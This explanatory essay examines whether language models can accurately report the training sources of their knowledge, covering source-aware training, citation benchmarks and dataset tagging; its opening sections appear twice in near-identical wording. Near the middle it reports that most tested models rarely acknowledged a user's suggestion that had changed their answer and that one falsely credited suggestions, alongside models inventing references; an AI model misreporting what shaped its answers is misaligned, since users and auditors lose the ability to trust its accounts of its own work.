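# Can language models' reports of their own training sources be trusted for transparency, copyright, data audits and tracing dangerous knowledge?

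## What does it mean for a model to report the source of its knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous collection of documents to write text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. It can then answer questions about what those documents covered. A *source report* is the model's own statement of where an answer came from, whether one training document or a whole body of training data. Authors who suspect that a company trained on their books, auditors checking what a dataset contained, and safety researchers looking for the origin of hazardous knowledge all have a use for such reports. Asking a model for its source takes little effort, whereas tracing the source without relying on the model's report requires the model's internal numbers, the training documents and heavy computation. Many developers publish neither the numbers nor the documents.

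How far anyone can trust the cheap route depends, to begin with, on what a model keeps from its training.

### What training leaves behind

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model receives ordinary text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then makes tiny adjustments to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, as 4 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by another 50 billion of "mid-training", during which the adjustments shrink to zero.

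*Fine-tuning* continues the process on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, then tuned the model on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, successful attempts are rewarded with a score, and training makes similar attempts more likely. *Parametric knowledge* is what the trained model can state from its weights alone, without being given a document.

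This procedure keeps no record of which document caused which adjustment. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of earlier OLMo models and inserted passages about things that do not exist, including a government of Mars. The probability that the model gave to an invented fact jumped just after it trained on the passage, then fell as it trained on other text. When the passage was repeated ten times, 100 steps apart, the probability rose with each repetition and partly fell back afterwards, but built up overall. The model retained roughly as much from ten paraphrases as from ten exact copies. A fact that a model can state has therefore probably built up over many encounters, in different wordings and from different documents.

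A single document leaves only a small trace in a model. Banaei and colleagues reran OLMo's mid-training stage with 7,814 documents swapped in, each chosen by coin flip from a matched pair, and compared the result with the original run, which used otherwise identical data. One exposure to a new document made its tokens about 2 percent more probable on average. Scientific papers that were not inserted also became more probable because the new run had trained on other scientific papers, and this effect was larger than that of including a particular paper. Even with the original run for comparison, the basic test detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a 1 percent false-positive rate. The experiment covers one small model and one stage of training, but it shows why a model has no record to consult when someone asks where a fact came from.

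### Three kinds of source report

The simplest kind of source report is a *prompted reference*, which an ordinary model gives when a user asks for its sources. The model composes the reference by the same prediction that produces the rest of its text, without looking anything up, joining real author names to a likely title and a well-known journal. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found that 14 to 95 percent were invented, depending on the model. The check was lenient, since a reference passed if its title closely matched that of an existing work.

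*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that models released by DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen in 2026 gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors when tested without internet access, and more fabricated ones. The paper conjectures that reinforcement learning with search tools rewards citing, and that models continue to cite when the tools are unavailable. Even a reference to a real work is little evidence that the model was trained on it, because the model can learn the title from other works' bibliographies.

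A *trained citation* comes from a model trained to name the document that contained a fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached a short code, or *document identifier*, to each document in a further round of pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions whose answers ended with the right code. Their documents consisted of made-up biographical facts. When asked where the fictitious Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the code of the document that contained the fact. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, using titles as identifiers. They also restricted the model's citations to titles in the collection, so it cannot invent a document but can still cite the wrong one.

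Another kind of report is the *membership answer*, a reply to "was this document in your training data?" *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) tests a similar question in an easier setting. It asks the model "Have you seen this sentence before" and counts a yes as proof that the sentence was among the examples in the model's prompt. When asked about training data, the model has only its weights to go on, and fine-tuning may have shaped how it talks about that data.

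Testers therefore often use less direct questions. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) describes a multiple-choice quiz in which the model must pick the option that occurs in a named dataset. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, question a model about a person or an organisation, starting from a few clues, and use a separate classifier to determine from the answers whether training included information about them. Both methods infer what was in the training data from the model's answers, without relying on its own account of its training.

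Most users now see a different kind of citation, in which an assistant searches the web and links to pages. Huang and colleagues call these citations *external* and citations from the model's weights *internal*. An external citation refers to text that the model has in its context while it writes. The reader can open the page, although *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with web search still fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the URLs they cited.

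An experimenter can also run a *removal test* on supplied text by taking the text away and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ask the question four more times without the text, and count the text as influential if the answer it pointed to comes back at most once. Running the same test on a training document requires training the model again without it.

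### Support, membership and causal influence

"The answer came from this document" can mean three different things. Suppose a pamphlet called *Harbour Notes* states that the lighthouse in Velmouth, an imaginary town, opened in 1874, and someone asks a model when the lighthouse opened.

*Support* is the claim that the document states or implies the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution, and it can require an exact match of words, a faithful paraphrase or a logical implication. Support doesn't depend on the model, so the same documents would support the same answer from a different model. Suppose the printer issued *Harbour Notes* after the developer had finished collecting data, and the model answers "1874", having learned the year elsewhere. The pamphlet supports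 the answer even though it wasn't in the training data and didn't cause the model to give that answer.

*Membership* is the claim that the document was in the training data. If the pamphlet was in the training data, but the model answers "1847" as it would have without the pamphlet, then membership is true, while support and influence are both false.

In practice, it can be unclear whether a text counts as a member of the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counts exact copies of sentences in two published training collections and treats membership as a matter of degree, since one sentence may occur once and another thousands of times. The count misses a copy if even a quotation mark differs. For sentences with fewer than about a thousand copies, the paper reports at most a faint trace of exposure in the models' predictions. Verbatim output does not settle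 the question either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model could still complete six target texts word for word after matching word sequences were filtered out of its training data.

*Causal influence* is the claim that a model trained on the same data without the document would have answered the question differently. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the answers by meaning. If the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, a retrained model that answers "3,475,000 meters" has given the same answer, while one that answers "At least 3,000 kilometers" has given a different one.

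A document can influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose the model is asked about the lighthouse at Corran Head, further along the same imaginary coast, which *Harbour Notes* never mentions. The model answers "1874" because the pamphlet tied that year to lighthouses in the region, and it would have guessed something else without the pamphlet. Influence without membership is impossible on this definition, because a document that was never in the training data can't be left out of it. The nearest case is one where the training data included a guidebook that paraphrased the pamphlet, but not the pamphlet itself. The pamphlet's author might well feel that the model had learned from her, but a removal test on her pamphlet would show no influence.

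The Corran Head case has a parallel in a real model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) estimated which passages most affected the factual answers of a model with 8 billion weights. When the model correctly completed a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. One extra training step on a passage picked by their method raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percent on average, against 0.52 percent for sentences known to state the fact. These figures measure the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, as a proxy for the effect of removing it from the start. As the models grew, the ranking by influence also moved closer to the ranking by whether a passage states the fact.

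For well-known facts, the most common case is probably that the cited document is one of many that give the answer. In this case, *Harbour Notes* gives the year and was in the training data, but so were four hundred other pages that give it. A model trained without the pamphlet would give the same answer. A model that cites *Harbour Notes* has correctly named a document that supports the answer and was in the training data, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the pamphlet caused the answer.

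A source report can make two errors, and what counts as either one depends on whether the report claims that a source influenced the answer or only that it supports the answer. *Omission* is failing to name a source that mattered, and *false attribution* is naming one that did not. Zhou and colleagues measure both errors by whether text supplied with the question influenced the answer. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven leading models they tested acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71 percent, but when the suggestion had made no difference, the model still credited it in 65 percent of cases. Many of those false attributions would count as correct if the test were only whether the suggestion supported the answer.

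### What each use needs

In a copyright dispute, membership matters first, because the complaint is usually that a developer copied a work into its training data. If the complaint is that an output reproduces the work, the claimant also needs the strictest form of support, matching words. Schemes that pay authors for their contribution to individual answers also need evidence of causal influence. For these schemes, Worledge and colleagues consider omission the more serious error, since leaving out a major contributor could have legal consequences. I would be cautious about applying that ranking in court, where a false attribution would mean accusing a developer of copying a book it never used.

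## What does it mean for a model to report the source of its knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It is trained on enormous collections of documents and can answer questions about what they covered. A *source report* is the model's own statement of where an answer came from, whether one training document or a whole body of training data. Such reports could be useful to authors who suspect that a company trained on their books, auditors checking what a dataset contained, and safety researchers looking for the origin of hazardous knowledge. Asking a model for its source takes almost no effort. Working out the source without relying on its report requires the model's internal numbers, the training documents and heavy computation, and many developers publish neither the numbers nor the documents.

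How far anyone can trust the cheap route depends, to begin with, on what a model keeps from its training.

### What training leaves behind

Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, the model reads ordinary text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, as 4 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by another 50 billion of "mid-training", during which the adjustments shrink to zero.

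*Fine-tuning* continues the process on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, then tuned the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Once training ends, the model works from its weights alone. *Parametric knowledge* is what it can state from those weights without a document in its input.

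Training does not record which document caused which adjustment. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of earlier OLMo models and inserted passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. The probability that the model gave to an invented fact jumped just after it trained on the passage, then fell as it trained on other text. When the researchers repeated a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the probability jumped each time and fell only part of the way back, so it increased overall. The model retained roughly as much from ten paraphrases as from ten exact copies. A model that can state a fact has therefore probably learned it from many encounters, in different wordings and from different documents.

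A single document leaves only a small trace in a model. Banaei and colleagues reran OLMo's mid-training stage with 7,814 documents swapped in, each chosen from a matched pair by coin flip, and compared the result with the original run, which used otherwise identical data. One exposure to a new document made its tokens about 2 percent more probable on average. Scientific papers that were not inserted also became more probable, because the new run had trained on other scientific papers, and this effect was larger than that of including a particular paper. Even with the original run for comparison, the basic test detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a 1 percent false positive rate. The experiment covers one small model and one stage of training, but it helps to explain why a model has no record to draw on when someone asks where a fact came from.

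### Three kinds of source report

The simplest source report is a *prompted reference*, which an ordinary model gives when a user asks for its sources. The model generates the reference by predicting text, as it does for the rest of its output, without looking anything up. It joins real author names to a likely title and a well-known venue. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science and found that 14 to 95 percent were invented, depending on the model. The check was lenient, since a reference passed if its title closely matched that of an existing work.

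*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, 2026 models in the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors, and more fabricated ones. The paper suggests as a plausible explanation that reinforcement learning with search tools rewards citing, and that models keep citing when they no longer have the tools. Even a reference to a real work is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because the model could have learned the title from other works' bibliographies.

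A *trained citation* has a firmer basis, because the model has been trained to link facts to their sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) continued a model's pretraining on documents of made-up biographical facts, each tagged with a short code called a *document identifier*. It then fine-tuned the model on questions whose answers ended with the right code. Asked where the fictitious Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the code of the document that contained the fact. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers. It also lets the model cite only titles that exist in the collection, which prevents invented documents, though the model can still cite the wrong one. The next section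 covers how often that happens.

Another kind of report is the *membership answer*, a reply to "was this document in your training data?" *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) tests a similar question in an easier setting. It asks the model "Have you seen this sentence before" and counts a yes as a sign that the sentence was among the examples in the model's prompt. For training data, the model has only its weights to go on, and fine-tuning may have shaped how it talks about that data.

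Testers therefore often ask less direct questions. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) describes a multiple-choice quiz in which the model must pick the option that occurs in a named dataset. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) question a model about a person or an organisation, starting from a few clues, and use a separate classifier to judge from the answers whether training included information about them. Both methods infer what was in the training data from the model's answers, without relying on its account of its own training.

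Users of web-connected assistants see a different kind of citation, where the assistant runs a search and links to pages. Huang and colleagues call these citations *external* and call citations from the model's weights *internal*. An external citation refers to text that the model can read while it writes. The reader can open the page, although *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited.

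An experimenter can also run a *removal test* on supplied text by taking the text away and checking whether the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Did the Model Use That?* by asking the question four more times without the text. They count the text as influential if the answer it pointed to comes back at most once. For a training document, the same test requires retraining the model without it.

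### Support, membership and causal influence

"The answer came from this document" can mean three different things. Suppose a pamphlet called *Harbour Notes* gives 1874 as the year the lighthouse opened in Velmouth, an imaginary town. Someone asks a model when the lighthouse opened.

*Support* is the claim that the document states or implies the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution, and it can require an exact match of words, a faithful paraphrase or a logical implication. Support does not depend on the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it. Suppose the printer issued *Harbour Notes* after the developer had finished collecting data, and the model answers "1874", having learned the year elsewhere. The pamphlet supports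 the answer even though it was not in the training data and did not cause the model to give that answer.

*Membership* is the claim that the document was in the training data. If the pamphlet was in the training data and the model answers "1847", as it would have without the pamphlet, then the membership claim is true, but the support and influence claims are both false.

In practice, membership in the training data is not always clear-cut. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), Nik Khah counted exact copies of sentences in two published training collections and treated membership as a dose, since one sentence may occur once and another thousands of times. The count misses a copy if even a quotation mark differs. For sentences with fewer than about a thousand copies, he found at most a faint trace of exposure in the models' predictions. Verbatim output doesn't prove membership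 either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers filtered matching word sequences out of the training data and could still get a model to complete six target texts word for word.

To claim that a document had *causal influence* on a model's answer is to claim that the model would have answered differently if it had been trained on the same data without that document. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the two answers by meaning. If the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, a retrained model that answers "3,475,000 meters" has not changed the answer, but one that answers "At least 3,000 kilometers" has.

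A document can influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose the model is asked for the date of the lighthouse at Corran Head, on the same imaginary coast, which *Harbour Notes* never mentions. It answers "1874" because the pamphlet tied that year to lighthouses in the region, and it would have guessed something else without the pamphlet. Influence without membership is impossible on this definition, because a document that was never in the training data cannot be left out. The nearest case is one where the training data included a guidebook that paraphrased the pamphlet, but not the pamphlet itself. The pamphlet's author might well feel that the model had learned from her, but a removal test on her pamphlet would show no influence.

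Something like the Corran Head case can happen in a real model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimated which passages most affected the factual answers of a model with 8 billion weights. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. One extra training step on a sentence picked by their method raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percent on average, against 0.52 percent for sentences that state the fact. These figures measure the effect of adding a sentence at the end of training, as a proxy for removing it from the start. Influence and support also aligned more closely in larger models.

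For well-known facts, the most common situation is probably that many training documents support the answer and no single one is needed for it. *Harbour Notes* gives the year and was in the training data, but so were four hundred other pages that give it, and removing the pamphlet would not change the model's answer. A model that cites the pamphlet correctly names a document that was in the data and supports the answer, but a reader would be mistaken to think that the pamphlet caused the answer.

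What counts as an error in a source report also depends on the claim being made. *Omission* is failing to name a source that mattered, and *false attribution* is naming one that did not. Zhou and colleagues tested for both errors by checking whether text supplied with the question had influenced the answer. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven leading models they tested acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71 percent, but it also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference. A scorer who checked only whether the suggestion supported the answer would accept these false credits whenever the two agreed.

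### What each use needs

In a copyright dispute, membership matters most if the complaint is that a developer copied a work into its training data. If the complaint is that an output reproduces the work, the claimant also needs the strictest form of support, which is matching words. Schemes that pay authors for their contribution to individual answers also need causal influence. For these schemes, Worledge and colleagues consider it a serious error to omit a major contributor, because the omission could have legal consequences. That judgement may not apply to a lawsuit, where a false attribution would mean accusing a developer of copying a book it never used.

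Dataset audits mostly need to establish only membership. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) lists organisations, regulators, content creators and model users as people who might want to check whether training included a given text. A common concern is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this happens most often because developers scrape web pages that list the questions. Auditors can sometimes ask about a whole collection, which is easier. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs of documents gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that training had included the collection. Omission is the worse error in these audits because a source the model fails to report looks the same as one that was never used. Audits of deletion requests under European data protection law also need to establish causal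 influence, since the developer has to show that the deleted data no longer affect the model.

Worledge and colleagues do not discuss dangerous knowledge, but their example of model debugging is similar to tracing it. A developer wants to find the training documents behind an unwanted output and remove them before the next training run. Worledge and colleagues argue that the developer needs documents that both influenced the output and contain its substance, because removing influential documents on unrelated subjects may not change the output's meaning. If the developer misses a document, the next model can still learn what the developer meant to remove, whereas wrongly naming a document means losing some harmless text.

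| Use | Who asks | Claims the report must establish | Error that does more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright disputes | Authors, publishers, developers, courts | Membership; matching words if an output copies the work; causal influence if payment follows individual answers | False attribution when the report serves as proof of copying; omission when it decides who gets paid |
| Dataset audits | Regulators, organisations, content creators, people who run benchmarks | Membership; causal influence for deletion requests | Omission |
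| Tracing dangerous knowledge | Developers and safety researchers | Causal influence and support together (membership follows from influence) | Omission |

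## How are models trained to cite their training documents, and how often are they right?

Training models to cite their training documents began with Khalifa and colleagues' source-aware training, which puts a code on each document before the model trains on it. Later work moved from invented biographies to real web pages and scientific papers, where the method works less well.

### Attaching a code to a fact

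Khalifa and colleagues continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on BioCite, a collection they built for this purpose. BioCite contains 100,000 documents of about four sentences each. Every document mixes facts about two to four made-up people, such as where one of them studied and where another was born. Each fact occurs in only one document, so every question has exactly one right citation. A document's identifier consists of the first three letters of each surname, with the surnames in random order. For example, a document about people called Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

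The researchers compared placing the code before the first sentence, after the last sentence, and after every sentence. The position matters because a model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. With the code at the end, the model practises producing it after a whole document, but must later produce it after a single fact when answering a question. With the code at the start, the model probably comes to expect a code before any facts, and both its answers and its citations got worse. Only placing the code after every sentence let the model cite documents it had never practised answering questions about.

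That version increases the number of training tokens by about 80 percent, and because the codes are not natural language, it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A variant that adds fewer tokens leaves the code at the end of each document and trains the model to give its answer, recite the rest of the source document, and then produce the code. This also worked on documents the model had not practised on and harmed its general ability less, but each cited answer comes with a stretch of recited text.

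Developers usually pack several short documents into one training sequence to make full use of their hardware. *Attention*, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one, normally reaches back across the whole sequence. A model predicting one document's code would therefore draw on facts from the document before it and learn to link those facts to the wrong code. Early runs showed that this severely hurt citation, so the researchers blocked attention across document boundaries.

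During fine-tuning, the model practised answering questions and adding the right code for only half of the documents. The researchers then tested it on 20,000 questions about the other half. The model had trained on those documents and their codes but had never seen a question about them, so a correct citation means it recalled a link formed in pretraining. The split also reflects a practical limit, because no developer could realistically write practice questions for every document in a full training collection.

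### Restricting the model to real identifiers

When a model writes a citation, software can restrict it to identifiers that exist in the collection, a method called *constrained decoding*. At each step, the software discards every token that would not continue one of those identifiers. After "bro-goo-", for example, only endings that belong to an existing document remain. Khalifa and colleagues combined this with beam search, which keeps several unfinished identifiers as candidates and ranks the finished ones by probability. With this restriction, even a model that knows nothing about the source will produce a valid identifier.

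Their main measure, Hits@1, is the share of correctly answered questions for which the top-ranked code is the right one. It was 47.3 percent with surname codes and 39.8 percent with random eight-digit codes. The model with surname codes answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly, and the model with random codes 95.9 percent. They therefore gave both a right answer and a right citation for about 42 and 38 percent of all questions, respectively. Both shares are far above chance, since a random pick among 100,000 documents would almost never be right.

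The model might guess a surname code from the surname in the question. The researchers checked 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname and compared the model's ten most likely codes for each person. The overlap averaged only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model doesn't give a fixed list of codes for each surname. The surname could still help it narrow down the codes, though. In the published example of two people called West, five of the six top codes contain "wes". The result for random codes is better evidence that the model isn't just guessing from the surname, because the digits give no such clue and the model still cited correctly about 40 percent of the time.

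The model also had to see each document in several forms. The researchers shuffled the sentences of every document to make three versions, which raised the collection from 5.7 million to 17.1 million tokens. When they instead copied individual facts into other documents, the answers improved but the citations did not. Real training data often repeat the same fact on many different pages, and this result suggests that models learn the fact from such repetition without learning a source for it.

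### Real documents and rewritten facts

Real documents are longer than four sentences, and people ask about them in words the documents never use. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, CitePretrainBench, to test citation under these conditions. Its collection holds about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages from the Common Crawl archive, scientific papers from arXiv, and RepliQA, a set of about 7,000 invented documents. The RepliQA documents were written after the tested models' training ended, so a model can only have learned their contents from this collection.

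The researchers chose titles as identifiers after a preliminary test with a small Llama model and the scientific papers. When given a paper's text and asked to rank the possible identifiers, the trained model put the right title first 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for numerical codes that grouped similar papers together. Because web pages often have poor titles or share one, the researchers used a language model to write new titles for many documents and merge near-duplicates, so that each title pointed to a single document.

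*Passive indexing* is close to the earlier recipe and places the title after each chunk of 768 tokens. *Active indexing* adds a large amount of synthetic text in which a language model has turned the documents into questions and answers. The synthetic text comes in two directions:

- Source to fact. A language model picks out up to ten people, places or other items in a document and writes questions that name the title. For example, it might ask when the White House was built according to the document "White House", and answer that it was built between 1792 and 1800.
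- Fact to source. The software collects two to four related passages from different documents, and a language model writes a task that requires combining them. The answer names a title after each claim, which is also the form that a cited answer takes later.

The source-to-fact text came to 1.28 billion tokens and the fact-to-source text to 1.47 billion, adding 2.75 billion tokens in total, about seven times the size of the original collection. The longest training run took 320 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. This work is done once, and afterwards the model cites without looking anything up.

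After this stage, the researchers trained every model to give cited answers, using a small set of example questions. They then tested the models on four question sets and measured *citation precision*, the share of citations that are right, and *citation recall*, the share of answers or claims for which the right source is cited. In the sets with long answers, a citation counts as right if a separate language model judges that the cited document supports the claim. In the sets with short answers, the citation has to match the single document the question came from.

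The table gives citation precision, in percent, for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The last column is for GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model. Huang and colleagues did not train GPT-4.1 but prompted it with three examples of cited answers.

| Question set | Sources and answers | Practice questions only | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
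| ASQA | Wikipedia, long answers | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| ELI5 | Web pages, long answers | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers, short answers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| RepliQA | Invented documents, short answers | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

Passive indexing barely helps. On scientific papers it gets about one citation in forty right, and repeating the title after each fact, which worked on BioCite, does no better there (2.5 percent). Active indexing raises precision on every set, by up to 30 points. Its recall is 25.7 to 33.6 percent, and the model omits the right source about as often as it cites a wrong one.

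GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than the Qwen model, including 93.0 percent on the scientific papers against 66.6, so ignorance of the subject does not explain its citation scores of zero. But the researchers could not restrict its output to titles in the collection, and it had no way of knowing the web pages' titles, which a language model had written for this benchmark. The comparison shows that a capable model does not learn to cite just by knowing the facts, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 would cite after the same training.

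Larger models did better. Qwen-2.5-14B reached 40.9 percent on the Wikipedia questions, the highest of any model on any of the four sets, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 39.3 percent on the scientific papers. More synthetic text also helped. In runs on the RepliQA documents alone, precision was still rising when the synthetic text reached sixteen times the size of the original documents. Repeating the same documents did not help. The quality of the synthetic text also mattered. When a small tuned model wrote it instead of GPT-4.1-mini, precision on RepliQA fell from 30.6 to 25.3 percent, even though there was more of it.

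### Is the model guessing from titles?

A model could cite well by choosing a title that sounds like the question, because a title usually describes its document. This happens on Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 20.0 percent on the Wikipedia questions without further pretraining on the documents. A smaller Llama model answered 34.7 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly, but 59.6 percent of its citations were correct. It could often name the relevant article without knowing the answer, so a correct citation to Wikipedia is weak evidence that the model learned the fact from that article.

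Huang and colleagues tested the suspicion on the invented documents. For each question and answer, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how close their meaning was to the text. The true title ranked 208th on average, and in more than 90 percent of cases at least one wrong title was a closer match. They then grouped the questions by how easy the true title was to guess. Precision was 55.9 percent where the true title was among the closest matches, 40.0 percent where it was hardest to guess, and 46.7 percent overall.

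So titles do help, but the model cites correctly about two times in five even when the title gives almost no clue. This is good evidence that it has learned links between facts and documents. But the 46.7 percent figure comes from a model trained on the RepliQA documents alone. The model in the table, which trained on all four collections, reached 24.4 percent on the same set. The smaller experiments could also use more synthetic text per document, so the drop can't be attributed to the size of the collection alone. Still, results from a few thousand documents may not hold for billions.

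In another experiment on the same documents, the researchers gave the model progressively less of the source and asked for the identifier each time, to find where the links fail. With active indexing, the model ranked the right title first in 95.2 percent of cases when given the full document, 72.8 percent when given part of it, 66.4 percent when given only the question and the correct answer, and 54.2 percent when given the question and its own answer.

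Only the last of these resembles real use. A developer who tested whether a model could name a document from its full text would get 95 percent and could badly overestimate how well the model cites its sources. Passive indexing is a starker example, because after many repetitions of the documents, the model named 74.6 percent of them from their full text but only 6.0 percent from its own answers, which was lower than before the repetitions.

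### What a precision of one in three means for a reader

About one in three citations from the Qwen model in the table is right. The others are usually real documents on a related subject. When a model is prompted for references in the ordinary way, a reader can catch a fabricated title by searching for it. That check doesn't work with constrained decoding, so the reader has to read the document to find the error. Most readers can't do that when the training collection is not public.

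Some of the wrong citations look convincing. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" when the right source was a document about Boston's infrastructure plans. When asked for the date of the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season in 2023, it gave an answer and cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which does not contain the date. Other citations are odd. The model gave a sound explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada. A reader who judged the sources by the quality of that explanation would have wrongly trusted them.

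The scores may be slightly too low on the short-answer sets. When researchers checked a model trained on the RepliQA documents, 7 percent of the examples cited a document that supported the answer but was not the one the scorer expected. A correction of that size would still leave most of the citations in the table wrong. In another 6.2 percent of examples, the citation was right but the answer was wrong, so a correct citation does not guarantee that the claim is correct. The scoring establishes only that a document supports the answer, so a citation scored as correct may still name a document that had no part in producing the answer.

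The results are better for someone who wants a shortlist. In the RepliQA experiment, the right title was among the model's ten most likely in 88.4 percent of cases when the model worked from its own answer. An auditor who holds the documents can read all ten, but a reader with a single citation and no access to the collection has much less to work with. The recited passage in the earlier biography experiment also helps an auditor who has the documents, because it can be compared with the real text, but it makes answers longer.

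Models answer more accurately with a good search tool than from memory. On RepliQA, answers were right 62.2 percent of the time with good retrieval, 31.9 percent when the model worked from its weights, and only 19.8 percent with poor retrieval. Huang and colleagues therefore see citation from memory as a fallback and a complement to search. That seems right for users who just want a reliable reference, but search doesn't answer questions about the training data, because a search engine can return a page whether or not the model was trained on it.

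### Naming a dataset instead of a document

Accuracy rises sharply when the model has only a few sources to choose from. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. They argue that developers don't need document-level citations because fixing a problem usually means removing or reweighting whole datasets.

During training, the model gets every example twice, once as an ordinary question and answer, and once with a special trigger at the start and a tag at the end for the dataset it came from. A developer who later adds the trigger to a question gets the answer and a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer. Mo and colleagues tested this on two open models with 8 billion weights and five datasets: invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The models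 trained on the first four by imitation and on the last by reinforcement learning.

On questions held out from training, the models named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time on average. However, the five datasets differ so much in subject and style that a reader who had seen a few examples of each could probably sort most questions too. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained to sort questions and answers by dataset without access to the larger model's weights, did slightly better, at about 98 percent. The models' high score therefore does not show that they use any information about their own training that an outsider could not infer from the text.

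Some of the other tests are harder to explain in this way. When the researchers turned two of the datasets into two-way multiple choice, so that the model answered with a single letter, the text-matching methods became far less accurate while the model's tags stayed accurate. But the model was still given the question, and a question's subject can reveal which dataset it came from. The researchers also replaced the single tag for the invented authors with 199 tags, one for each author, and report that the model's accuracy held up better than that of the outside methods. Tagging individual authors is closer to citing a document, but each author is a distinct person with a distinctive name.

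In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models on facts with one tag each, then asked questions that required two of the facts. In more than 99 percent of cases, each of the two correct tags appeared at least once in ten attempts. The test did not penalise wrong tags that appeared alongside them, so the figure accounts for missing citations but not false ones. The models answered only 20 to 30 percent of these questions correctly.

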